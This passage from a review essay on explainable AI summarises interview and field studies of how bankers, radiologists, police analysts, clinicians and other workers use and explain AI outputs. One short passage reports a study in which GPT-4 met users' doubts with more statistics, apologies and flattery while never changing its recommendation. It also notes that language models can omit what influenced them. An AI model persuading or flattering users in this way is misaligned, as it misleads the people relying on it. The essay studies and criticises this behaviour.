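The study also shows that loan officers have their own needs. The head of AI at a bank said that representatives needed a justification when the bank turned a customer down, and also looked for ways to turn refusals into approvals because they had an interest in granting more loans. Another participant said that sales staff were often more curious about a refusal than the customer was. A loan officer and a refused applicant could both use the statement "With less debt, you would have got the loan," but the applicant would have to repay the loan, while the officer's interest may end once the bank approves it.

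Hong and colleagues recruited participants through acquaintances and referrals, and they acknowledge that they did not hear from people in every role they describe. Most of their evidence about trust therefore comes from people who wanted others to trust them. Their findings fit Miller's claim that explaining is a social activity, but the people explaining often also needed their listeners' approval.

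### Questions that change during a project

*Who needs to know what, when?* (Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews of about an hour with 30 employees of a large technology and consulting company, held in August and September 2019. All had worked on software that analyses text and had explained such software to others. They described who had wanted an explanation, what they had to explain, how they did it and what went wrong.

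While building a model, team members wanted to see its inner workings. One researcher demonstrated a tool for finding the part of a language model responsible for gender bias, so that he could remove that part's influence. When clients saw an early version, they asked about the training data, whether the model would suit their own data, and whether it complied with the law. After launch, clients asked why a result differed from what they had expected and what they could do about it.

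Explanations that worked for engineers often failed with clients. A researcher who worked with doctors and academics first showed them diagrams of the model and even equations, but within a few weeks she was showing only examples and a general description. A product manager recalled that business users found a chart of LIME's percentages confusing, partly because the percentages did not add up to the model's confidence figure, and asked for a short text instead. LIME's numbers need not add up to the model's output, so the confusion was reasonable.

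Clients also asked whether an explanation pointed to something they could change. A data scientist gave the number of dependants on a loan application as an example of an input that nobody can usefully change. Leaving such inputs out of explanations would make sense for someone seeking a loan next year, but not for someone who wants to contest the decision, because an input they cannot change, such as their age, may be what makes the refusal unlawful.

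The company had its own reasons to limit what explanations disclosed. One developer had to explain a model without revealing too much about how it worked, and another participant feared that explanations of employees' forum posts would identify the people who wrote them.

Dhanorkar and colleagues could not interview clients, so the accounts of clients' confusion are second-hand. The accounts of how explanations changed are more convincing because participants were describing their own work and often showed the slides or dashboards they had used. These accounts support the pragmatists' view and also suggest that one recipient may need different explanations at different times.

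### Users of a bird-identification app

For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) spent about an hour interviewing each of 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. (Sunnie Kim, who led the study, is not the Been Kim who defined interpretability with Doshi-Velez.) They chose users ranging from beginners in birding to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who worked with it.

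The interviews included a survey based on IBM's question bank and mock-ups of four kinds of explanation. One was a heatmap of the important areas of the picture, and another showed similar examples. The third explained the result by naming parts or features of the bird as concepts, and the fourth by comparing them with typical cases, called prototypes.

All participants wanted practical information to help them get better results from the Merlin app. Those who knew a lot about AI or were especially interested in birds also wanted to know more about how the system worked. Participants said they would use explanations to decide when to trust Merlin, learn to identify birds themselves, take better pictures or recordings, and give the developers feedback. They preferred part-based explanations, which seemed to them closest to how people reason.

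Rudin's proposed network for identifying birds explains its results in much the same way, so the participants' preferences give some support to her approach to images. But the researchers had no access to Merlin's model and made the explanations up. The preferences therefore cannot show whether a true explanation of Merlin would look like that, or whether the participants would use it as they intended.

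A birdwatcher also has little to lose and can take another photograph. Like the birdwatcher, though, a loan applicant may want to give the system better input, and he needs to know which income and debt figures the lender used before he can correct them. An engineer debugging the model may have no reason to show him those figures.

### Explanations in the language of the factory

*The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) extended the evidence to manufacturing and related industries. The researchers, all from Siemens, held 36 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. They started with hypotheses, such as that explainable AI helps data scientists communicate with domain experts, and asked each participant about those relevant to their role.

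Data scientists depended on domain experts to choose data and judge whether a model's behaviour made sense. Without that help, they could need months to build up the necessary knowledge. Explanations made the exchange easier, but only if they were in terms the expert already used. Decker and colleagues give the example of a model trained on raw sensor readings over time, which might have to be explained in terms of frequencies. The Siemens-led study therefore suggests that companies have to translate an engineer's explanation before it can help a domain expert. Erasmus and colleagues would call this translation interpretation.

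The people who look after a model in use would have different needs. Participants wanted explanations to help identify the cause of a fault, judge its urgency and decide what to do next, much as an engineer at Infineon wanted a system to show him where to look. Some participants expected service technicians or operators to do this work with training, while others thought only data scientists could.

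Some needs were specific to developers. Data scientists disliked taking responsibility for models they struggled to test, and explanations relieved them of part of that responsibility. Yet they also said that explanations often did not help in deciding whether a model was ready for use in a factory.

The study is broad but hard to check. It contains no direct quotations, and the number of data scientists is 19 in the text but 11 in the table. Only one participant was a domain expert. Most of the hypotheses were favourable to explainable AI, which may have encouraged agreement. Even so, Decker and colleagues did not confirm them all. They found little evidence that explanations would support audits, and could not establish that explainability was a strategic priority for companies.

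### What practitioners mean by explainability

Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, asked 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German, to define explainability. The interviews lasted 35 to 55 minutes and also covered what the practitioners did to make systems explainable, what difficulties they faced, and which other qualities they had to trade off against it.

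Habiba and colleagues sorted the definitions into four groups: transparency and trust, understanding decisions, insight into the model, and safety and the avoidance of bias. The answers varied with people's jobs and audiences. An AI architect described turning a black box into a white box, which is close to Rudin's demand. A data scientist working on property software wanted to tell non-technical people what data the system used. Pragmatists would expect this variety, but 14 people are too few to separate the effect of a job from personal taste.

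Ten participants had trouble explaining systems to non-technical people. The lack of standard methods seems to be a general problem that is somewhat worse outside engineering. In Habiba and colleagues' table, five of the seven participants who named end users as an audience had no standard practice, compared with four of the eight who named engineers (one participant named both). "End users" here also included business teams and regulators. Habiba and colleagues draw a sharper division than their table shows when they conclude that data scientists may use LIME and Shapley values for technical and legal audiences but have no standard methods for end users.

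Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared industry with academia in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. This study is separate from the interviews about the AI Act, which Dhaini also led. The researchers interviewed 15 people who worked on software for analysing or producing text, from December 2023 to September 2024. Participants said how they distinguished explainability from interpretability, why they used explanations, what made an explanation useful, and whether existing methods were good enough.

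Seven of the 15 participants used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Ten associated explainability with the reasons for an output, and ten associated interpretability with a model's internal workings. The academics' definitions varied more than the practitioners' did, so the confusion over terms may come more from research than from industry. The comparison is weak, though, because the paper's table lists ten people from industry and five academics, while its limitations section gives nine and six.

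The two groups largely wanted the same things from explanations. Most used them to justify a model's outputs and win users' trust, and many also used them for debugging. They wanted explanations to be faithful to the model and easy to understand. SHAP and LIME were the most popular methods, but 11 of the 15 said that their methods did not meet their goals. This is evidence that approximation has not yet solved the problem, even for specialists. Participants also reported that an explanation that made sense to them could be unclear to a client, and they recommended a different explanation for each kind of user.

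### People who build and use AI agents

Employees who build their own tools from language models can be both developers and users. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology organisation who had built systems of several language-model agents and used them in their daily work. Five had non-technical roles, such as product manager or designer. The agents divide up a task and pass messages to one another, so one agent's mistake can spread and is hard to trace to its source.

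The interviewers asked about participants' experience with these systems, why they had adopted them and what transparency meant to them. Some participants wanted transparency mainly for developers, who need to see the inner workings to find faults. One thought it was too early to offer ordinary users much transparency. Another said developers need detail while users are better served by summaries, but a third participant wanted both groups to be able to follow the agents' messages step by step.

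Several participants thought users most needed to know what a system could not do. One remarked that products normally come with a list of what they can do and very rarely with a list of what they cannot. This need matches part of DARPA's definition of an explainable system, but neither an attribution nor a counterfactual would meet it.

A log of agents' messages resembles the record from which MYCIN produced its explanations, but language models write the messages and may leave out something that influenced them, as they do when they follow a hint without mentioning it. Naik and colleagues chose participants who both built and used the systems. These participants could compare builders' and users' needs from experience, but they knew far more than a colleague who only receives the finished tool.

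### Where the interviews agree and differ

| Study | Who answered | Whose needs they described | What those people wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | About 50 people, many of them data scientists or engineers | Mainly engineers | To debug, monitor and audit models |
| Hong and colleagues | 22 people, mostly data scientists | Builders, breakers and consumers | Trust between colleagues; reasons they could act on |
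| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 30 employees of a technology company | Project teams and clients | Inner workings at first; later, reasons for surprises |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 users of a bird app | Themselves | Practical help in using the app |
| Decker and colleagues | 36 people, mostly in industry | Data scientists, experts and operators | Familiar terms; causes of faults |
| Habiba and colleagues | 14 practitioners | Engineers, business teams and end users | Different things for different audiences |
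| Dhaini and colleagues | 15 practitioners and academics | Themselves and their users | Faithful and simple explanations |
| Naik and colleagues | 13 builders of agent systems | Themselves and less technical users | Traces for developers; limits and summaries for users |

Participants in nearly all the studies reported that an explanation made for engineers does not automatically serve anyone else. This evidence is fairly strong because it comes from different industries and from people who had tried to explain real systems. The evidence about what other people need instead is weaker, since in most of the studies developers were speaking for them. Only the birdwatchers were ordinary users speaking for themselves, and none of the studies set out to interview people whom a system had denied a loan or some other benefit.

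The disagreements are mostly about how much to tell people outside the development team. Some participants in the Siemens study wanted to hide the AI from users as far as possible, as long as users could still look into causes. Some builders of agent systems would let users read the full logs. Both preferences may suit the products concerned. But a developer who dislikes answering questions, or a company that wants to protect its technology, also has a reason to decide that users need only a summary.

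On the whole, the interviews support the pragmatic view, because what people wanted from explanations varied with their role and purpose. But they do not show that the pragmatic view is enough. Dhaini and colleagues' participants wanted explanations to be faithful as well as simple, and an applicant needs a guarantee of faithfulness more than an engineer does, because the applicant cannot check the explanation. Bhatt and colleagues found that many organisations still used simple methods such as logistic regression, probably in part because these were easier to interpret, which fits Rudin's view.

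The older studies describe tools and laws that have since changed. In 2020, explanations rarely reached the public, but now a chatbot writes one for anyone who asks. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that this has not met the need, because fluent reasons can look like understanding while giving users no reliable way to find out what would change the output. Engineers also have a new problem. According to Dhaini and colleagues, SHAP and LIME take too much computation to be practical on large language models.

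Half of Habiba and colleagues' participants named end users as an audience. This may mean that companies have moved beyond the practice of 2020, although they may not yet serve the end users their staff name. The organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study only hoped to offer customers explanations in the future. Since the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 2025, lenders in the European Union have had little choice, because an applicant refused by an automated system can demand an explanation.

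## Whether users need the model's reasons or a way to check its output

The company interviews mostly reflect the views of developers. A radiologist or police analyst, by contrast, has to decide whether to act on the output of a model they cannot inspect. The model's reasons might help them decide, but a radiologist might also be helped by looking at the scan again, which requires no explanation of the model.

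### Three radiology departments with unexplained results

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a large American teaching hospital (called "Urbanside" in the paper). Starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours over ten months watching 40 radiologists at work. They took notes on over 1,000 cases, including some without AI, and held 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or breaks. The radiologists were also training students and often explained their thinking aloud, so the researchers could record reasoning that would normally go unspoken.

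Each department had its own AI tool, based on neural networks. According to published research, all three tools performed about as well as radiologists, but none provided reasons for its results. Radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the tool's result, and the two differed in most of the observed cases.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan in many thin slices | Eight mammogram images | One X-ray of the hand |
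| Tool's result | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes on suspected abnormalities | An age in years and months |
| Radiologists' own uncertainty | High | High | Lower |
| Workload | Strong pressure to work quickly | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight cases among 40 to 50 others a day |
| Use of the tool's results | Regular | Rare | Rare |

### A lung scan with three unexpected marks

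Lung radiologists look for nodules, small spots that may be cancer. On a CT scan a nodule appears as a white circle, but so do hundreds of normal structures. To tell them apart, a radiologist scrolls through neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule ends abruptly. Changing the contrast also helps, and an older scan may show whether the spot has grown.

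In one case, a radiologist whom the study calls Dr. T finished his own reading of a scan before he opened the tool's results. The tool had marked three possible nodules that he had not flagged, without indicating why. He went back to the scan and examined each area, trying to relate the mark to what he could see. He rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. He had his own reasons for each decision, though he still didn't know the tool's.

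Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", meaning the ways experts relate a tool's conclusion to their own. The name is slightly misleading, because the radiologists questioned the scan and not the tool. The questioning took extra time, which they considered well spent. When a technical fault made the results unavailable, Dr. V messaged and then phoned a technician, worked on another case while she waited, and reluctantly finished her report without the results. She said the tool occasionally found something real that she had overlooked.

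The researchers had no long-term records of patients' health, so they could not tell whether these diagnoses were more accurate or whether Dr. T was right to accept two marks and reject the third.

### Why the other two departments made little use of their tools

Breast radiologists usually glanced at the areas their tool had marked and dismissed them. They could zoom in and compare earlier mammograms, but their hardest question was whether an abnormality was malignant, and they often could not answer it by looking again. Malignant tissue can closely resemble healthy tissue, and colleagues often disagreed. The tool also marked many harmless specks of calcium. Dr. C said of the marked and unmarked specks, "They all look identical to me." After years of checking such marks in under three minutes per patient, the radiologists had concluded that checking them was a waste of time.

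The radiologists also ignored the tool when it did not mark something that worried them, since they would not cancel a biopsy because of a missing mark. In one case, a radiologist had called a patient back because of an area that the tool had left unmarked. A week later, Dr. L examined new images and judged the area benign. The patient might have avoided the extra tests if the first radiologist had followed the tool, although nobody knew how her health would develop.

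Bone-age radiologists estimate how far a child's skeleton has matured by comparing an X-ray of the hand with textbook pictures, one for each year of age. They considered this a simple task and had welcomed an AI tool that estimates bone age. Dr. D judged one boy to be between 8 and 9, while the tool put him between 9 and 10, closer to 10. She rechecked the X-ray and textbook, found nothing new, and kept her estimate. The tool's answers were more precise than the textbook allowed, and radiologists couldn't tell from an age alone which bones to check.

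Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that radiologists in these two departments either ignored the AI results or accepted them with little reflection, although in most of the cases they describe in detail, the radiologists ignored them. They suggest that the lung department differed because its tool reduced uncertainty, its radiologists had more time than those reading mammograms, and CT scans gave them more to examine. Attitudes to AI did not differ noticeably between departments, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools similarly.

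All of this is plausible, but the departments differed in several ways at once, and three cases are too few to separate the causes. The type of question may have mattered as much as the quality of the images. Scrolling through the images often lets a radiologist tell whether a white circle is a nodule or a vessel, but it often doesn't show whether a speck of calcium will turn out to be cancer.

### Whether opacity was the problem

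The lung department case is good evidence that experts can use a result without knowing the model's reasons, provided they can check it against something else. Dr. T based his diagnosis on what he saw in the scan, and another radiologist could look at the same places. The case counts against the view that a serious decision always requires an interpretable model.

The other two departments support the opposite conclusion. Their tools performed well in published tests, but the tools' output had little effect on diagnoses, and radiologists kept asking what the tools were responding to. A leader of AI research at Urbanside told the researchers that users need no explanation if they can see that a tool performs well. There is good reason to doubt this, since both departments rarely used their tools despite the good test results.

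Dr. D wondered whether the bone-age tool relied on the wrist, because in that case "we would maybe disagree with it". Existing software could show which parts of the X-ray most influenced the tool's output. That explanation might have answered her question, but Urbanside had not installed the software.

All three tools were similarly opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why one department used its tool and two did not. Opacity may still have been the deciding factor where radiologists had no other good way to judge the result. We can't tell from the study, because none of the departments tried an explanation. A map of the important areas might have helped Dr. D if it was faithful to the model, which is doubtful for techniques that highlight similar areas in trained and untrained networks. A breast radiologist with three minutes per patient might have ignored a map as well. Lebovitz and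 colleagues say that interrogation is no substitute for explainable tools, and that explanations would make interrogation easier but not guarantee that anyone did it.

Radiologists also have to justify their conclusions to other people. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, draw on fieldwork in breast screening and in meetings where teams plan cancer treatment. They argue that clinicians are constantly accountable to colleagues and to the organisation, and that they use an AI system's account of its result in giving their own. If someone asked Dr. D how she knew that the answer was 11 years 8 months, she would have to say that she didn't, whereas a lung radiologist could point to the nodule. The model's reasons therefore seem to matter most when the user has no independent evidence to offer.

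### When people can check an output

Fok and Weld (2023) propose a general theory of checking in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that when a person makes a decision with advice from an AI system, an explanation improves the decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the advice. They leave out other uses of explanations, such as debugging and audits.

One of his examples is a system that states whether a maze has a way out. A person who sees only "yes" must trust the answer or solve the maze. If the system also highlights a path, the person can check that it doesn't cross a wall, without knowing how the system found it.

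An output that people can check is useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose that a system is right in a share *a* of cases and a person working alone is right in a share *h*. If the person can recognise every correct answer and solves the remaining cases as well as usual, their accuracy together is

a + (1 − a) × h.

In Fok's example, a system that is right only 10 per cent of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent, or from 50 to 55 per cent. The formula leaves out the time that checking takes, which put the breast radiologists off. But it helps to explain how a tool that often marks the wrong places could still be valuable to the lung department, while a bone-age tool that matched radiologists' verdicts of normal or abnormal in over 95 per cent of test cases went largely unused.

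Users can often check what a tool marks, but not whether it missed something. A highlighted path through a maze is wrong if it crosses a wall, but the maze may still have another way out. A lung radiologist can examine a circle that the tool draws on a scan, but if there are no circles, she has no particular spot to check. Urbanside's lung radiologists still found the absence of circles reassuring. Dr. W said she felt very comfortable reporting that there was no nodule when she saw none and the tool marked none. She was then relying on her own reading and the tool's track record, without any new check.

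Experts may also check a model's output poorly. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that physicians may rely too much on AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a simulation in which radiologists followed wrong AI results. Urbanside's rule of judging before looking at the tool may have partly protected against this.

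For many decisions, users cannot check the model's output at the time. A loan officer can compare a refused applicant's income and debt with his bank statements, which might reveal a mistake in the data. But once the lender has refused him, nobody can find out whether he would have repaid. A counterfactual doesn't settle that question either, because it describes only the model.

Asking a language model to justify its output doesn't independently check it either. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 consultants used GPT-4 to recommend an investment in one of a fictitious company's clothing brands. The researchers, who included Hila Lifshitz from the radiology study, logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model tended to produce more statistics in its favour, then apologies and flattery, without changing its conclusion.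 The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat. Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Both objections weaken the study as evidence about current models, but the advice doesn't depend on the study, because a justification from the same model adds no outside evidence. Dr. T, by contrast, could compare the tool's marks with the scan.

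### A tool that gave police analysts the reasons

A German police unit tried explanations, which Urbanside's departments did not have. Its SKALA team, part of the State Office for Criminal Investigations of North Rhine-Westphalia, predicts each week which residential areas face a higher risk of burglary. Analysts at regional police agencies evaluate the predictions and pass them on, and officers may then patrol those areas more. The analysts cannot verify a prediction when it arrives. Even a week without burglaries does not show that the prediction was wrong, because the patrols may have prevented them.

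Beer, Mindlin and colleagues, in *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, observed and interviewed four analysts from three police units in early 2025. A few weeks later, the analysts tried an explanation tool in sessions of about an hour. They could select an area on a map, read about it, and choose from a list of questions. The answers included LIME's weights, counterfactuals, and the smallest set of facts sufficient for the prediction.

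The analysts generally liked the tool, and two said it improved their understanding of the model. They also valued information they could not see before, such as the number of crimes in an area and socio-economic data. This information is partly evidence about the area itself, which they could use to form their own opinion. One analyst wanted to know why the model had *not* selected a certain area. Existing tools at IBM had also failed to answer this kind of "why not" question.

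Beer and colleagues found 58 passages about difficulties in understanding the tool, many of them concerning its "scientific" language. The model's inputs were statistics such as the number of offences within a certain distance and period, and the analysts did not think about burglary in those terms. One analyst's ideal explanation was that burglars avoid an area because its residents are poor and "can't afford watches". That is easy to understand but might have little to do with the model's calculation. The analysts also found some answers interesting but irrelevant to their work, and some analysts struggled with counterfactuals even when the language was clear.

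The tool also affected the organisation. Previously, SKALA had passed on predictions without the uncertainty behind them, which sociologists call uncertainty absorption. The tool let the analysts see how incomplete the information was. This might help them judge predictions better, but they would also have to take on some of the responsibility that SKALA had carried.

A major limitation of these findings is that the researchers had no access to SKALA's model, so they trained a substitute using 10 of the 120 available inputs. In some regions the substitute identified only a quarter of the areas labelled as at risk. In others it found about half, but nearly four-fifths of the areas it marked were false alarms. The analysts were therefore reading explanations of a model that often disagreed with the one they used. Beer and colleagues accept that this may account for some of the puzzling counterfactuals,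 though not for the trouble with statistical inputs.

The study is a pilot with four participants, and four of its authors work for the office that makes the predictions, which may have made the analysts more polite. It still shows that providing reasons is not enough if users cannot connect them with what they know. Several analysts expected to keep asking SKALA's staff directly. Two thought the tool would be most useful to newcomers. This fits Rahman (2026), a qualitative study of clinical decision support, which found that explainability is critical for initial trust but matters less as users gain experience and learn how useful a system is. At Urbanside, lung radiologists had learned from experience to value their tool, while breast radiologists had learned to disregard theirs.

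### Clinicians who test the system themselves

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews that Simone Mingels held in 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. She asked what information clinicians need from AI systems that support treatment decisions. Clinicians wanted to know which patients had supplied the training data, so that they could judge whether the model suited their own patient. One gave the example of a model that does not apply to pregnant women or people with a body mass index over 30. The clinicians also wanted warnings about misuse, and performance figures that related to treatment decisions.

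The area under the curve (AUC), a common performance metric, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect ranking. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be bad if its balance between missed cases and false alarms was wrong for the question at hand.

Mingels and Penders reanalysed the same interviews in November 2026 to ask how clinicians make sense of AI in practice. Clinicians considered it more important to know how to interpret and act on an output than to understand how the model works. They also experimented with the model, which Mingels and Penders call "tinkering". One clinician said that for an unusually fit 80-year-old he would enter an age of 70 to see how the prediction changed.

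This resembles a counterfactual explanation that the clinician produces himself, and it can show him how strongly age affects the model's output. But it does not check the prediction, because the result for age 70 describes a different patient, and a fit 80-year-old may not respond to treatment like an average 70-year-old. Some AI experts wanted the software to block inputs outside a model's intended range, while some clinicians thought they should decide for themselves when a model applied.

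The interviews are limited evidence against explanations. Clinicians commented on three formats for documenting a whole model, none of which gives the reasons for an individual output. Of the 26 clinicians invited, 18 declined, and those who took part may have been unusually interested in AI. The researchers relied on what clinicians said they did, whereas Lebovitz and colleagues watched radiologists at work. Both analyses use the same 16 interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

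Most of the clinicians said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess an AI system independently. Many had worked with prediction models, and a doctor cannot check a prediction during a consultation the way a radiologist can check a result against a scan. They therefore relied on developers, expert review boards and regulators. One clinician complained that the rules for medical devices included no real clinical validation, and wanted AI systems to go through staged trials like those for new medicines. Such trials would check a model's predictions against what later happened to patients.

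## Whether an explanation must match what the model did

Clinicians who cannot check a prediction rely on other people to vouch for it. Some researchers who have spent long periods inside companies think most explanation works this way. They see explaining as work that people in an organisation do for one another, and the model as only part of what they have to explain. This makes it harder to say how much faithfulness matters, because people can be satisfied with a colleague's explanation even if it is wrong about the model.

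### Explanation as work between colleagues

For their ethnography *Explaining Machine Learning Practice*, Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2024) observed a large financial services company from the inside. They propose making "machine learning practice", the whole network that creates models and puts them to use, the main thing to explain, rather than the model itself. At the company they found an "ecology" of explanations, many of which were tied to particular situations and influenced one another. They consider the technical methods of explainable AI partial and limited, but valuable because these methods establish that an organisation has to explain decisions that involve machine learning.

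The company appears to be LV= General Insurance, a British insurer owned by Allianz. According to Bristol Digital Futures Institute's *Explaining AI decision making*, the project began in July 2020 and placed researchers in the insurer's data science team. Gutierrez Lopez stayed for three years and used observation, focus groups and interviews. An early account of the findings, in Lancaster University's *DSI Weds Lunchtime Talks* (2021), reports that people inside and outside the technical teams produced explanations and had different expectations of what needed explaining and why.

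On this view, explaining why the loan applicant was refused includes explaining the choices people made. A data scientist at the lender could use the four-row table to explain the applicant's score of 60. But the applicant was refused because somebody set the limit at 50, and with a limit of 65 the same score would have got him the loan. Somebody also decided which past loans counted as unpaid when the lender trained the model. To explain those choices, the lender has to ask the people who made them.

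Other authors also look beyond the model. COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt publishes on Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning* summarises a 2022 article in which Mireille Hildebrandt argues that explanations should deal with how people classified the data, for example what they treated as the correct answer, instead of mapping a network's internal operations. Smart and Kasirzadeh argue in *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) that some morally important outputs may also need an explanation in terms of social structures. For the applicant, this might include why wages are so low where he lives. *Emergent, not Immanent* (2026) draws on the philosopher Karen Barad, who holds that knowledge emerges from particular interactions in which the knower and the thing known shape each other. This is close to the opposite of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's idea that a trained network already contains its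 explanation.

Under the organisational view, an explanation can be about more than the model, but it must still be accurate. If a manager tells the applicant that a regulator requires the limit of 50, when the lender actually chose it to meet a profit target, the explanation is false even though it isn't about the model.

Explanations from software also need interpretation. In *Negotiating Explainability in the Development of Sociotechnical Intelligence*, Reynolds, Clinch and Swinglehurst followed the creation of an AI system for healthcare and found that technical attempts to open the black box led to a lot of interpretive work. This work was itself opaque, because people often ignore its social side. A faithful attribution can therefore become unfaithful when a colleague puts it into words.

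Researchers who spend three years inside a company can discover explanations that nobody would mention in an interview. But if they are on good terms with the company, they may find it harder to publish something that embarrasses it. The insurer's data scientists worked on this project and presented it jointly with Gutierrez Lopez, and one of them calls it the "blueprint of a perfect collaboration" in Bristol Digital Futures Institute's *Insurance partnership creates blueprint for ‘perfect collaboration’*.

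### A trading firm and its neural network

Companies also have to explain models to themselves. In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, Borch and Min (2022) studied a trading firm's efforts to explain the predictions of the deep neural network behind its automated trading. They found that these efforts were partly anthropomorphic, treating a machine in human terms, and partly technomorphic, treating people in terms of machines. They compare the result to companionship between species. A shepherd, for instance, can learn what a dog is likely to do without knowing how its brain works. By Páez's standard this could count as understanding, since it lets a person anticipate behaviour, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants the actual steps of the calculation.

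In *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, Hansen and Borch (2021) argue that models reduce uncertainty about the market but create "critical model uncertainty", because nobody can explain how and why a neural network reaches its predictions. They draw on 182 interviews in the finance industry from late 2017 to late 2020, including 45 with people who applied machine learning to investment, trading or risk. Their argument suggests why a trading firm would want an explanation even though its profits and losses soon show how well the network is doing. Past profits don't show whether the network will keep working when the market changes.

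The problem has not gone away. Borch's later book, based on over a decade of fieldwork, covers trading systems that the University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) describes as increasingly opaque "even to their designers".

A comforting but false explanation would be no use to such a firm, because the firm would lose money by acting on it. But when someone explains a decision to a customer, a false explanation mostly harms the customer rather than the person giving it.

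### Three workplaces with decisions that staff could not overrule

*‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares three organisations in which an AI tool had taken over decisions that experts used to make. The experts could not easily overrule the tool but still had to present its decisions to other people. The three researchers had each studied one of the organisations separately and noticed what the cases had in common while discussing their work.

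| | Bank | Seed company | Recruitment department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | German bank with about 135,000 employees | Developer of plant varieties with about 3,000 employees | Consumer goods firm with over 200,000 employees |
| Fieldwork | January 2019 to January 2025 | March 2021 to April 2023 | October 2018 to April 2022 |
| Observation | About 31 days | About 170 days | About 180 days |
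| People who explained | 55 loan consultants | 15 seed sorters | 35 recruiters |
| People who received explanations | 15 customers | 8 supply chain managers | 21 senior managers |
| Reasons the tool supplied | One page of bullet points | Graphs and lists of important features | Personality scores and graphs |

The numbers of people come from the paper's table of interviews and informal conversations. The numbers for recruitment add up to 56, but the text gives the total as 46. The difference doesn't affect the findings, which are based as much on observation as on interviews.

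According to Mayer and colleagues, the reasons that all three tools gave were approximations of why the tool made a decision. Staff who repeated these reasons word for word could therefore still have misinformed their listeners, as Rudin's dilemma predicts.

### Loan consultants who invented reasons

Before 2017, the bank's loan consultants followed some fixed rules, such as not lending to unemployed people, but used their own judgement in borderline cases, where they might agree to a loan at a higher interest rate. When they refused a loan, they gave a reason the customer could easily understand, such as existing debt.

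The bank then handed the decision to an AI tool. Consultants typed in the customer's data, clicked a button and read out the result. After a refusal, the tool also produced a page of reasons, which often made no sense to the consultants. One consultant described a refused customer with an above-average income and no debts. The page gave "unstable financial situation" as the reason.

Consultants kept this page from customers, for instance by not turning the screen towards them, and explained the decision in their own words. When the tool's reasons puzzled the consultants, they made up others. If the page gave low income as a reason, but the consultant thought the customer's income was above average, the consultant might blame a new income threshold or a bad credit history. One consultant found it convenient to attribute new thresholds to inflation or the currency market, and asked, "How should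 the customer know?"

The consultants did this partly because they could not explain what they did not understand, and partly to protect their position. Customers had always seen them as experts, and a customer who learned that the consultant only entered data might apply online next time. Rudin's remedy, a model that people can read, would have let the consultants understand the decisions, but it might have weakened their position, since customers could read the model too.

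In one meeting the researchers observed, a consultant told a customer that he had been refused because of a problematic credit history. The customer was surprised because he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry he didn't know about. "Mhm, okay, weird," the customer replied. Other customers deferred to the consultant's expertise or decided to try another bank.

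A customer who believes such an explanation may spend weeks trying to correct a credit record that has no errors, and still not know what to change before applying again. The explanation would also fail to meet the legal duty to explain, which the Court of Justice spelled out a month after the fieldwork at the bank ended.

The consultants never changed their approach. Most customers applied for a loan only once or a few times over several years, and those who left unconvinced seldom complained. By 2025, the bank's managers worried that customers would see no reason to choose a bank with branches and personal advisers.

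The bank case shows that people sometimes notice an implausible explanation, but it is much weaker evidence that they notice an unfaithful one. The customer with no debts was puzzled because the reason clashed with something he knew about himself. An invented income threshold would not have clashed with anything he knew, and he might have been satisfied with it. The study also doesn't show that the explanations failed because they were false, since it had no comparison group of customers who saw the tool's own page. The phrase "unstable financial situation" on that page would probably have puzzled a debt-free customer just as much.

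### Seed sorters who learned to read the images

Seed sorters used to judge seeds by looking at them and rubbing them in their hands. They then chose which of 150 characteristics, such as colour or shape, to sort by. They told supply chain managers how good a batch was and what was wrong with it, and the managers used this to decide which buyers should get which seed.

The company's new machines combine X-ray, chlorophyll and light-based images with a trained model. They sort each seed immediately after evaluating it, so nobody can reverse the decision. Sorters often could not tell why a machine had rejected a batch. One sorter sometimes disagreed with the machine but later heard from buyers that the seed was good.

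At first the sorters behaved much like the loan consultants. They looked at a rejected batch, found a visible defect and presented it as the reason, without knowing whether the model had used it. One admitted that sorters would "say something about the color or the size" even when the model had based its decision on something else. Supply chain managers accepted these answers as long as they could use them to plan their work.

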